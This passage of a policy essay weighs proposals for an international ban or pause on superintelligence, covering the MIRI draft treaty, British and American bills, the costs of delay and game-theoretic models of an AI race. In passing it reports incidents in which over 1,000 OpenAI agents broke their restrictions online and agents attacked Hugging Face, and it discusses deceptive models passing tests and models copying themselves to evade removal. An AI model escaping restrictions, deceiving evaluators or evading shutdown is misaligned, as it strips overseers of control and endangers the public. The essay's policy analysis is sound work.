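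Article V limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100 chips. Companies would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors can monitor them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so a hidden cluster just under the size limit could break the training limits only slowly. Article VI tracks new chips from the factory to the data centre and lets the Council cap annual production, so that nobody can stockpile enough to develop advanced AI quickly. Article VII requires chips to be switched off if inspectors can't establish what they are doing.

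Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across scattered sites. States could not fund, host, teach or publish research in the prohibited category. The closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. American courts have never settled whether that rule is compatible with free speech, and a similar rule for AI would affect far more people.

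The agreement would leave a good deal legal. People could keep using existing chatbots, factories could keep making chips, and researchers could build specialised systems for drug discovery, climate modelling or industrial robots, provided that these systems do not advance general abilities. The paper admits that the agreement would still mean forgoing valuable uses of AI, giving up the American lead and exposing some secrets to inspectors.

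### States that stay out or leave

States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. In *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025), MIRI adds that members could ban imports of AI services from those states and discourage researchers from moving there. Denying chips would work well if China joined, because America, China and their allies control nearly the whole supply chain. A state with few chips might still make progress through better methods, though MIRI thinks this would take many years.

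If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, Article XII would let members respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its AI facilities. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would remain open to attack if it resumed dangerous work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no terms this strict, and North Korea left it and built nuclear weapons.

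These threats would be believable against a small country, but much less so against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and could refuse to disable anything. They would also be hard to inspect against their will, because inspecting a suspected secret site requires the Council's consensus, so either country could block a search of its own territory. The earlier draft on the book's website avoided this by letting a majority of a 15-member council decide. Neither country would be likely to accept that, and the later draft relies instead on each country's intelligence services to watch the other.

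### How the authors expect states to get there

Scher and colleagues illustrate their staged approach with one possible path:

1. America and China promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals and similar systems, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports once a year on their most powerful systems, and warn each other of large training runs.
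3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. They put the full agreement into force and bring in other countries.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and concentration of power.
6. States build superintelligence once they have solutions.

The dialogue that Washington and Beijing began in 2026 is at the beginning of this path. If each step took a year, the limits would not take effect until about 2030, later than the deal in Plan A. Starting early may therefore not halt development any sooner. Its main advantage might be that negotiators would already have a tested text and working inspections when alarm gave them political support. MIRI makes much the same point when it says that a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support, or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers might prompt rapid action.

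The draft is also becoming outdated, as Scher and colleagues predicted. They wrote that it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", and repeated this in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026. But they let people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. An agreement signed now would probably need to control what the best existing models do, as well as training. This supports the warning about delay, but it also means that a treaty as simple as the draft may no longer be an option.

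### Would states join without being paid?

Yudkowsky and Soares think states that understood the danger would need no reward for joining. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on their book's website, they argue that a government that expects superintelligence to kill its own people has no reason to build it, and would "desperately wish" to sign a treaty and help enforce it. They cite North Korea, which broke international rules to get nuclear weapons but has never used them, because its leaders don't want to die. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the agreement to the alliances that former enemies have formed against a common threat.

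The North Korean example supports only part of the claim. North Korea built the weapons, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe that building superintelligence is the fatal step. A government would stop before building it only if it thought the technology was deadly to its owner, whereas North Korea's rulers saw the bomb as protection.

The less leaders value a compromise, the more strongly they must believe in the danger before they should prefer a treaty. Carlsmith scores outcomes from zero, for extinction, to one, for the state's own world order. On this scale, a state should prefer a treaty that removes nearly all the risk if the compromise that follows is worth more than the state's chance of surviving a race. If the chance of extinction is 95%, a compromise worth just over 0.05 is enough, so almost any government would sign. If the chance is 5%, the compromise must be worth more than 0.95.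 Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some state might gamble at 5%, but they consider that estimate far too optimistic.

Scher and colleagues claim more boldly that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make leaders act. That holds if leaders think extinction is so much worse than any political defeat that they would value the compromise at, say, 0.99. Leaders who care a lot about who dominates the world might value it less. MIRI doesn't rely on fear alone. Its proposal would also give members access to computing and have rich countries help poorer ones pay for monitoring.

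Yudkowsky and Soares accept that leaders may never come to share their view, but warnings have persuaded some politicians. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who spent years on nuclear disarmament, calls for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). He contrasts AI with the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. AI scientists can offer no such calculation, and many of the best-known think the danger is real. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has joined more than 125 parliamentarians who regard superintelligence as a threat to national and global security.

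Governments have been harder to convince. In September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support it, though they were considering narrower measures. That month Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* (2026) gives both bills little chance. Bills from individual British MPs rarely become law, and Sanders's bill conflicts with the policy of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress.

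Events also played a large part in the American bill. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders justified it by citing recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In one, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and worked together to break their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. So far, argument alone has persuaded individual politicians, including some with serious security experience, but no government that would have to give something up. The incidents of 2026 have done more than earlier warnings to put a ban on the agenda, but they have not been enough to bring one about.

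### Defining what is banned

A treaty also has to specify what companies may not do, and "no superintelligence" is too vague for that. A technology lawyer makes this objection in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly human abilities in every field. If the law bans whatever could cause human extinction, a court can be sure of a violation only after the extinction, when nobody is left to enforce the law. Vague terms are tolerable in a murder trial because society survives a wrong verdict. In an AI ban, they would encourage companies to work as close to the legal limit as they can, as multinationals do with tax law.

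The lawyer would instead ban specific precursors and punish anyone who builds them, whatever their intent. Suggested examples are the abilities to replicate without help, acquire resources on a large scale and deceive systematically. The model is nuclear arms control, which sets thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The lawyer warns that if AI experts don't define such thresholds, politicians will fall back on compute limits, and company lawyers will find ways around them.

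The objection is valid, but it has little bearing on the MIRI draft. Article II does define superintelligence by outcome, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be building one, so a prosecutor would only have to prove how much compute the developer used.

That leaves a disagreement about whether to limit compute or abilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities, but nobody can measure those until a model exists, and by then it may be too late. A deceptive system might also pass a test for deception. The nuclear examples support Scher and colleagues more than they support the lawyer, because a quantity of plutonium is much more like a quantity of computation than like an ability to deceive. But compute becomes a worse guide as methods improve, and tests of ability do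 not have that weakness. A workable treaty would probably use compute to decide which projects need permission, and tests to decide when to tighten the limits. Article XIII of the draft already allows for such tests.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the text that Sobel introduced, tries to combine the two approaches. ControlAI, a campaign group, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security by overcoming the army, government, intelligence services or police. The bill then regulates three kinds of precursor:

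- **Resources**, above all compute, whose suppliers would record who uses it and for what.
- **Skills**, namely breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
- **Accelerants**, chiefly AI that does AI research with little human direction. Pursuing this on purpose would be a crime.

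People who build superintelligence deliberately or recklessly could go to prison for life, and companies could face fines of 10% of their worldwide turnover or more. These rules are much clearer than a ban on extinction, but they have gaps. Research counts as automated only if no person has approved its aims and methods before each important stage, so a company might avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on plans that an AI wrote. The rule on skills may be too broad. Ordinary improvements in a model's programming also make it better at breaking into computers, so a strict regulator could use the rule to stop most work on leading models.

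The American bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is even looser. Its definition includes any AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which arguably describes systems already on sale. Violators could face 20 years in prison, so courts would want a narrower definition. The bill's summary leaves much of the detail to a new federal agency, and the bill would pause advanced AI development until that agency had written its rules.

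### Building the means to stop

Some people would prepare for a halt now and decide later whether to call one. MIRI's *AI governance to avoid extinction* (2025) calls the necessary technology, laws and institutions an "Off Switch", and the institute favours building one and then using it for an international halt. The work includes locating the chips, developing ways to monitor them, setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and training inspectors. Governments would also agree to avoid steps that make a treaty harder, such as building secret data centres. Much of this is useful even without a halt, since it would also help governments investigate accidents or catch smugglers.

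Britain has debated a national version. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel promoted, might be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. A British switch would not cover the data centres in America and China where companies train most of the leading models, so its main value would be as an example to those two countries.

People who want a halt now object that merely preparing for one would let development continue while officials built the means to stop it, and any new model might be the one that is too dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this approach in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* and advise against it, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. MIRI's governance team works on such plans anyway, in case governments will accept nothing stronger.

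Shulman and Kokotajlo would welcome most of the preparation, but it doesn't settle their main concern, whether the other side will stop too. A president with a working switch might refuse to use it for fear that China would not use its own. Shulman would therefore want the United States to keep its lead as insurance. Both camps would also have to agree on what should trigger a halt. The precursor abilities that the lawyer and ControlAI list could serve as triggers. For instance, governments might agree in advance to stop training when any model can copy itself to new computers and evade removal. Such a promise would be easier to make before anyone knew whose model would gain that ability first.

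Opponents of any ban worry about who would control the switch. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more. Governments could reduce the risk by requiring several countries to approve a shutdown, but each extra approval would slow a shutdown in an emergency.

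## The case against a ban at any stage

Many of the best arguments against a ban come from people who take the danger seriously. They object that a ban would lead to deaths while it lasted, give too much power to whoever enforced it, let authoritarian states catch up, or fail in practice. Governments would face these problems whether they signed early or late, though some would be worse under a long ban than a short one.

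### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence worked as its developers hope, it might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, so each year without it would mean more deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them at once, but who will certainly die of the disease later without it.

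His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He supposes that safe superintelligence would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, *p* would have to be below 33%.

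The 97% figure comes from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it, but most supporters of a ban want to build it later, when it is safer. Bostrom therefore models a risk that falls as safety research advances. The best delay in this model is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress, because fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to build superintelligence. Under many assumptions, Bostrom would move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His analysis is therefore an argument against an early or very long ban, and gives some support to Shulman's plan of saving the delay for the end.

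Carlsmith accepts the structure of this argument but thinks Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom's 40 years imply that about 2.5% of people die each year. Carlsmith uses the actual death rate, about 60 million a year out of 8 billion, or 0.75%. This is the better figure for a short delay, and it matches Bostrom's own count of daily deaths. Carlsmith also considers humanity's survival as a whole, and puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

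These figures show how fast AI risk must fall for another year's delay to be worthwhile. Let *h* be the yearly background risk, *p* the risk from AI if developers go ahead now, and *q* the risk if they go ahead in a year. Going ahead now gives a 1 − *p* chance of reaching a good future. Waiting gives a (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*) chance, because it requires surviving the year first. Waiting is better when *p* − *q* is greater than *h*(1 − *q*). The table applies this rule and gives the best total delay in two examples, on the generous assumption that safe superintelligence would remove the background risk entirely.

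| Background risk | Fall needed this year if AI risk is 50% | Fall needed this year if AI risk is 10% | Best delay if AI risk starts at 10% and halves every 2 years | Best delay if AI risk starts at 50% and halves every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year (Bostrom, individuals) | 1.3 points | 2.3 points | about 1 year | about 9 years |
| 0.75% a year (Carlsmith, individuals) | 0.4 points | 0.7 points | about 4½ years | about 24 years |
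| 0.1% a year (Carlsmith, humanity) | 0.05 points | 0.09 points | about 10 years | about 51 years |

Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily meet these targets for several years, though perhaps not for decades. A ban as long as MIRI expects makes sense only if the danger starts high, research reduces it slowly, and future generations matter a great deal. MIRI's staff believe all three. Someone who puts the initial risk at 10% and expects quick progress should want a much shorter halt. Over several decades, the 0.75% figure also becomes too low, because people alive today would grow older.

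Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out, and he warns in the preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full judgement would have to include other important factors. Even among people alive today, delay affects some far more than others. By his figures, a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a roughly 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, so waiting a year poses little risk to them, while a dying patient might not live that long. Dario Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But some older people would rather wait. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the argument for speeding up abhorrent, and thinks AI may prevent him from reaching 65.

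Heart patients also decide for themselves whether to have surgery, whereas a few companies and governments would accept the risk of advanced AI for everyone. A ban need not stop medical progress. The MIRI draft allows specialised AI for drug discovery, which could save some of the lives Bostrom counts as lost. But Carlsmith suspects such systems would deliver less than their supporters hope. He also warns that other dangers may grow during a halt, especially if existing AI makes biological weapons easier to build.

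### Who would control the halt

Carlsmith supports restraint overall, but his biggest worry about it is that it could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve or forbid a technology without owning it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and several manufacturers compete for its approval. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that AI regulation could work the same way within one country.

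The United States and China have no neutral regulator above them. If an American company wanted permission to train a stronger model, international inspectors would need to see how it worked. The US government would assume that anything Chinese inspectors saw would reach Beijing, where it might help a secret research project. The two governments could avoid this problem by sharing all their methods, but then the leading country would lose much of its advantage. If they approved nothing, a temporary ban would become permanent. They could also put all advanced development into one joint project, or let one country grow strong enough to enforce the rules on everyone else. Carlsmith finds these last two options the most dangerous, because whoever decided when AI could advance would also control the most powerful systems.

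Enforcement could threaten freedom as well. Inspectors can count large data centres without watching many people, but they would have to watch a great many to be sure that nobody is improving AI methods in secret. Carlsmith describes such surveillance as extremely scary, and much worse than anything needed to control chips.

Supporters of a ban reply that the race is also likely to concentrate power. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that an army of automated drones might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that companies may also become too powerful. A halt would give legislatures time to guard against both. Even a government that doubts AI could escape human control might welcome a halt, because it would also prevent a rival from gaining military supremacy. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to publish their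 decisions, and giving their powers an expiry date.

These safeguards would help, but they might not protect countries other than the United States and China. Under the MIRI draft, the two countries' vetoes would protect them from each other, but they could still agree to keep everyone else permanently behind. Plan A's open research addresses this risk better, though it would require more from the United States. A simple halt on large training runs would need much less central authority than a system that also decides who may resume. Concentration of power is therefore a weaker objection to a halt than to the institutions that would manage a restart.

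### Giving up ground to authoritarian states

For many American policymakers, the decisive objection is that China might take the lead in AI. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this concern. A lasting dictatorship with superhuman AI would be a catastrophe even if humanity survived. A treaty could in principle hold every country at its current level, but in practice it might give authoritarian states the time or the methods they need to catch up.

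The best-known alternative to a ban is the "entente" that Amodei proposed in a 2024 essay, which Carlsmith quotes. In this alliance, democracies would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly and deny key equipment to their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported them, as the carrot. He hoped that authoritarian states would eventually join by choice, though the limits on their AI would not be voluntary at first. Unlike a ban treaty, the entente would let the leader keep developing AI while restraining its rival.

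Amodei develops the idea in his June 2026 essay, which imagines powerful AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre. It could, for example, assign 10 million of them to military strategy and another 10 million to making drones. He writes that a nation three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Members of the coalition would trade chips freely, defend each other, coordinate safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. They would remain sovereign, and other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards.

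The great practical advantage of this plan is that it can begin without China's consent. But it depends on a three-year lead, about four to five times the seven to nine months that now separate American and Chinese models. A shorter lead might matter as much during an intelligence explosion, when a few months could bring years of progress, but pressure to cut corners on safety would also be greatest then.

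A very large American lead might itself be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need strong AI but cites a warning that Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort while they still could, if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Bauschard also asks what a lead in AI models is worth without factories, energy and engineers, and why Amodei assumes that such powerful systems would stay under American control. On the last point, the entente depends on alignment succeeding at least as much as a treaty does, and it leaves less time for alignment work.

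Amodei's position on slowing AI has changed. He once told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that it was "absolutely correct" to say that China would overtake America if America slowed down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, reports that in January 2026 Amodei considered slowing AI essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he was calling for a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying weak models would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones, but he argued that today's models are very useful for such research.

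Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei as saying that any slowdown by democracies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian states. But Amodei also hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically dangerous, and the present lead is at most nine months. To gain the rest, America would have to lengthen its lead, slow China by restricting chips and distillation, or persuade China to slow down too. Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that Chinese developers don't care about losing control of AI. If they do care, persuading China is more realistic than Amodei suggests.

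On 30 November Amodei still rejected any pause, but on 6 December he wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try", as AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported. The freeze would also have to be verifiable, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). The two statements are less contradictory than they sound, because a verified global freeze would remove one of his earlier objections, that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first, though it would still delay AI's benefits.

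By late 2026, Amodei opposes a unilateral pause but not every ban, and his main doubt is whether China would agree to one. He still has a major disagreement with MIRI because he believes that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei also runs a company that a halt would hurt, although its six-week delay shows that he will accept some loss. On the doubt about China, the research group AI Impacts asks what would stop the heads of the leading companies from agreeing to a mutual pause and taking the idea to Beijing. This might well fail, but nobody can be confident of that until somebody has tried. Assuming that the other side will refuse could also be self-fulfilling, as in the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes.

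### Ball's five questions

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, doubts that the details of a pause can be made acceptable in a free society. In March 2026 he put five questions to supporters of a deal between the United States and China, which Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* published:

1. What exactly must happen before the pause ends, who decides, and what if the two countries disagree?
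2. Would America need capital controls to stop its investors from funding chip factories, data centres and laboratories in other countries?
3. Would it have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers?
4. How should supporters deal with the fact that autocracies commonly use such controls?
5. Do these problems mean that every country able to host large data centres would have to sign?

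Supporters have reasonable answers to the questions about money and people. American investors could fund a laboratory in a third country, but the laboratory would achieve little without advanced chips, and the MIRI draft would deny chips to any country outside the agreement. Democracies also have milder tools than closing their borders. The United States already bans some investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, and since 2022 it has required Americans to get a licence to help with advanced chip production in China. A treaty could extend such rules to prohibited AI work elsewhere without restricting other investment or ordinary travel. If only a few hundred researchers are critical, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the rules on work would seriously affect few people. But those people would lose the freedom to practise their profession, and their number would grow if knowledge of dangerous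 methods spread.

These answers depend on the countries that make chips and chip-making equipment, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A deal between the United States and China alone would not be enough, so Ball's fifth question is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the problem as purely bilateral. But at first, the few countries that make chips and chip-making equipment matter much more than the rest of the world.

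The question of how to end the pause is harder. Under the MIRI draft, America and China would have to agree to relax the limits, so if they disagreed the ban would continue. This rule is clear, but it gives each country a reason to be dishonest. A country that expected to be weaker after the ban could keep insisting that AI was unsafe, and its rival could claim too early that the problem was solved. Agreeing on precise tests in advance would reduce such disputes, but nobody yet knows which tests would prove a superintelligence safe. Carlsmith prefers to approve development one step at a time, with standards for each new level of AI. Negotiators could then begin with systems that researchers understand fairly well, though they would face a new dispute at every step.

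### Is AI too unlike nuclear technology?

Many treaty proposals borrow from the rules that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons this approach could be misleading. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI also has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and essential. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the need for them. Finally, even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful gradually.

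The article concludes that governments should build on existing bodies that regulate particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. This would be sensible for most AI, because a hospital's diagnostic software raises different problems from a bank's lending system, and neither is dangerous in the way a bomb is.

It would do much less about an AI that escapes its developer's control before anyone puts it to a particular use. The article concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, making it more like a nuclear weapon, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Supporters of a ban want a treaty entirely because of that possible exception. In June 2026 Amodei compared current models to aircraft, which need testing and licences, but said that later ones might be more like nuclear materials that someone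 could make into a weapon.

AI's many uses are also less of an obstacle to a ban that allows most of them. AI Frontiers suggests that freely available models slightly behind the best may soon be good enough for most business and military work, which it says would make control harder because countries would no longer need large stocks of controlled chips. But these models would also make a ban on stronger ones easier to accept, since countries would give up less. The scarcity objection is more serious. Chips are hard to make, but they are not as closely tied to dangerous AI as uranium is to a bomb, so controlling them would probably delay dangerous AI by years rather than prevent it permanently.

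Nuclear controls began after the bomb had been used in war, and AI Frontiers attributes them to the unique global agreement about the danger that followed. No AI incident has yet produced similar agreement.

### Threats instead of a treaty

Rival states might also restrain each other without signing anything. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors proposed in 2025 that countries could deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. If the United States seemed close to building a system that would let it dominate China, China might hack the project or damage its data centres. Expecting this, American leaders might decide not to build the system. Carlsmith sees a real advantage in this approach because it grows out of existing rivalries and does not require governments to create a strong international authority.

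But he also calls it "dangerously unstable", since it depends on countries being unable to defend themselves against sabotage. A country with better AI might use that AI to protect its networks, or move its most important computers underground. The threat could then fail against the leader, the most important country to stop. A rival that saw those defences going up would have a reason to attack before they were ready. Sabotage also does little to destroy ideas, because a laboratory that loses its computers still has its methods.

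Countries sometimes attack weapons programmes, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Each government might doubt that the other would take that risk.

Deterrence can also support a treaty, as it would in Plan A and the MIRI draft. The treaty adds an agreed definition of a forbidden project and a way to inspect a suspected one before attacking it. Without these, a government would have to rely on its spies to judge how close its rival was to a dangerous system, and a mistake could lead it to start a war over a project that was no threat.

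## Whether visible danger would bring states to agree in time

Shulman and Kokotajlo expect governments to want an agreement once they can see the danger. But the same evidence could make a government race harder, because an AI that can break into any network is a weapon as well as a hazard. How governments react will depend partly on how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they expect their rivals to stop too.

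### How evidence could change the game

In the race that Carlsmith describes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the risk of extinction is 50% if a state builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Keep the values of 0 for extinction and 1 for the state's own order, and add 0.3 for its rival's order and 0.65 for a mixture of the two. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. These values are only illustrative, but they give the following averages for the state:

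| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0.585 | 0.12 |
| **State rushes** | 0.5 | 0.31 |

If both states hold back, the result is worth 0.9 × 0.65, or 0.585. Rushing alone is worth only 0.5, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same. If it expects its rival to rush, it should rush too, because holding back is then worth 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12, and rushing is worth 0.31. This makes the situation a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

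Each state therefore has to guess what the other will do. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.585*q* + 0.12(1 − *q*), and rushing is worth 0.5*q* + 0.31(1 − *q*). Holding back is better only when *q* is above about 69%, so a state would need a lot of trust in its rival to choose it.

Suppose new evidence changes the estimated risk of rushing, while the risk of going slowly stays at 10%. In the next table, the risk is always ten points higher if the rival wins.

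| Risk of extinction if the state wins the race | Value of rushing alone | How sure the state must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 45% | 0.55 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 69% |
| 60% | 0.40 | 46% |
| 70% | 0.30 | 30% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 9% |

If a state puts the risk below about 41%, rushing alone is worth more to it than the 0.585 it would get if both states stopped, so it would rush even if it knew that its rival had stopped. Above that level, as further bad news raises its estimate of the risk, the state needs less trust in its rival to accept a deal. A government that puts the risk at 70% can accept much weaker assurances than one that puts it at 50%. This is the best theoretical reason to think that an agreement might become possible quite suddenly.

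But 41% is a high threshold. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, most AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. The survey did not ask about a race between states, which would be more dangerous, but a government that took its estimate from a typical expert would probably rush. The threshold also depends on how much the state values a compromise. If it valued the mixed order at 0.9 instead of 0.65, it would hold back alongside its rival at any risk above 19%.

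Enforcement also lowers the threshold, because a state that can't rush alone only has to prefer a joint halt to an open race. Suppose the risk is the same whoever wins, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning. The open race is worth 0.86 to the leader if nobody dies, so the leader should want an enforced halt only if it thinks the risk is above 32%. The follower should want one at any level of risk, because the race is worth at most 0.44 to it, less than a halt is worth. This fits Kokotajlo's guess that the United States would be harder to persuade than China.

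Evidence can also push a state towards racing. A successful hacking test shows that advanced AI could help a state defeat its enemies, which may make sharing power with a rival look worse. If the value of the mixed order fell from 0.65 to 0.55, a joint halt would be worth 0.495, and a state that put the risk of rushing at 50% would rush. Carlsmith adds that a state that sees no danger will race whatever others do, and may not even want an agreement that stops everyone. So the evidence has to convince both governments that AI could escape human control, not just that it is powerful.

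### RAND's model of the race

Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, reached a similar result with a different model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development of AGI. The winner receives *A* and the other country receives a smaller amount, *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance *x* of winning, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of disaster.

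Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average. If this gain is larger than the shared cost *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the race is a coordination game, in which joint restraint and joint acceleration are both stable. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 18. If the countries estimate the shared cost at 17, both accelerate, although each would be better off if neither did. If they estimate it at 19, they can keep to an agreement.

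A longer version of the model bears more directly on timing. The countries now choose in each of many rounds, and *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Until it arrives, each country earns *C* per round from ordinary AI if both show restraint, while a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. If the countries must choose one policy and stay with it, joint restraint is stable when:

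((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

*F* is probably larger than *C*, since a country with faster progress has better products to sell. Suppose it is larger by 5 and the countries put the shared cost at 28. Restraint is then stable only when *p* is below two-thirds, meaning that AGI has more than a one-in-three chance of arriving in the current round. Everyday profits outweigh the danger until AGI gets close, so under these assumptions the countries would be able to agree late but not early.

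The opposite happens if the countries think the prize outweighs the danger. Suppose they put the shared cost at only 13, and restraint earns them 5 more per round than acceleration, perhaps because the public trusts careful companies more. They can then cooperate while AGI is distant, but not once its chance of arriving in a given round is above one-half. Waiting therefore helps only if countries come to see the danger as greater than the prize before AGI is close.

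Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. They conclude that a deal also requires each government to know that the other shares its assessment, and to have a way to check that the other is keeping its word. They accept that real countries may disagree about the danger, or expect different gains from winning. A country that expected to gain more would be harder to persuade to hold back, even if both had seen the same evidence.

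Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about cooperation. They start from two beliefs that might lead the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. They argue that if both are true, a race raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of AI, and could undermine liberal democracy. They call the situation a trust dilemma and conclude that cooperation is achievable. But this depends on leaders accepting the whole argument, and many governments have accepted that the winner would dominate without accepting that the race itself is so dangerous.

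### What became visible in 2026

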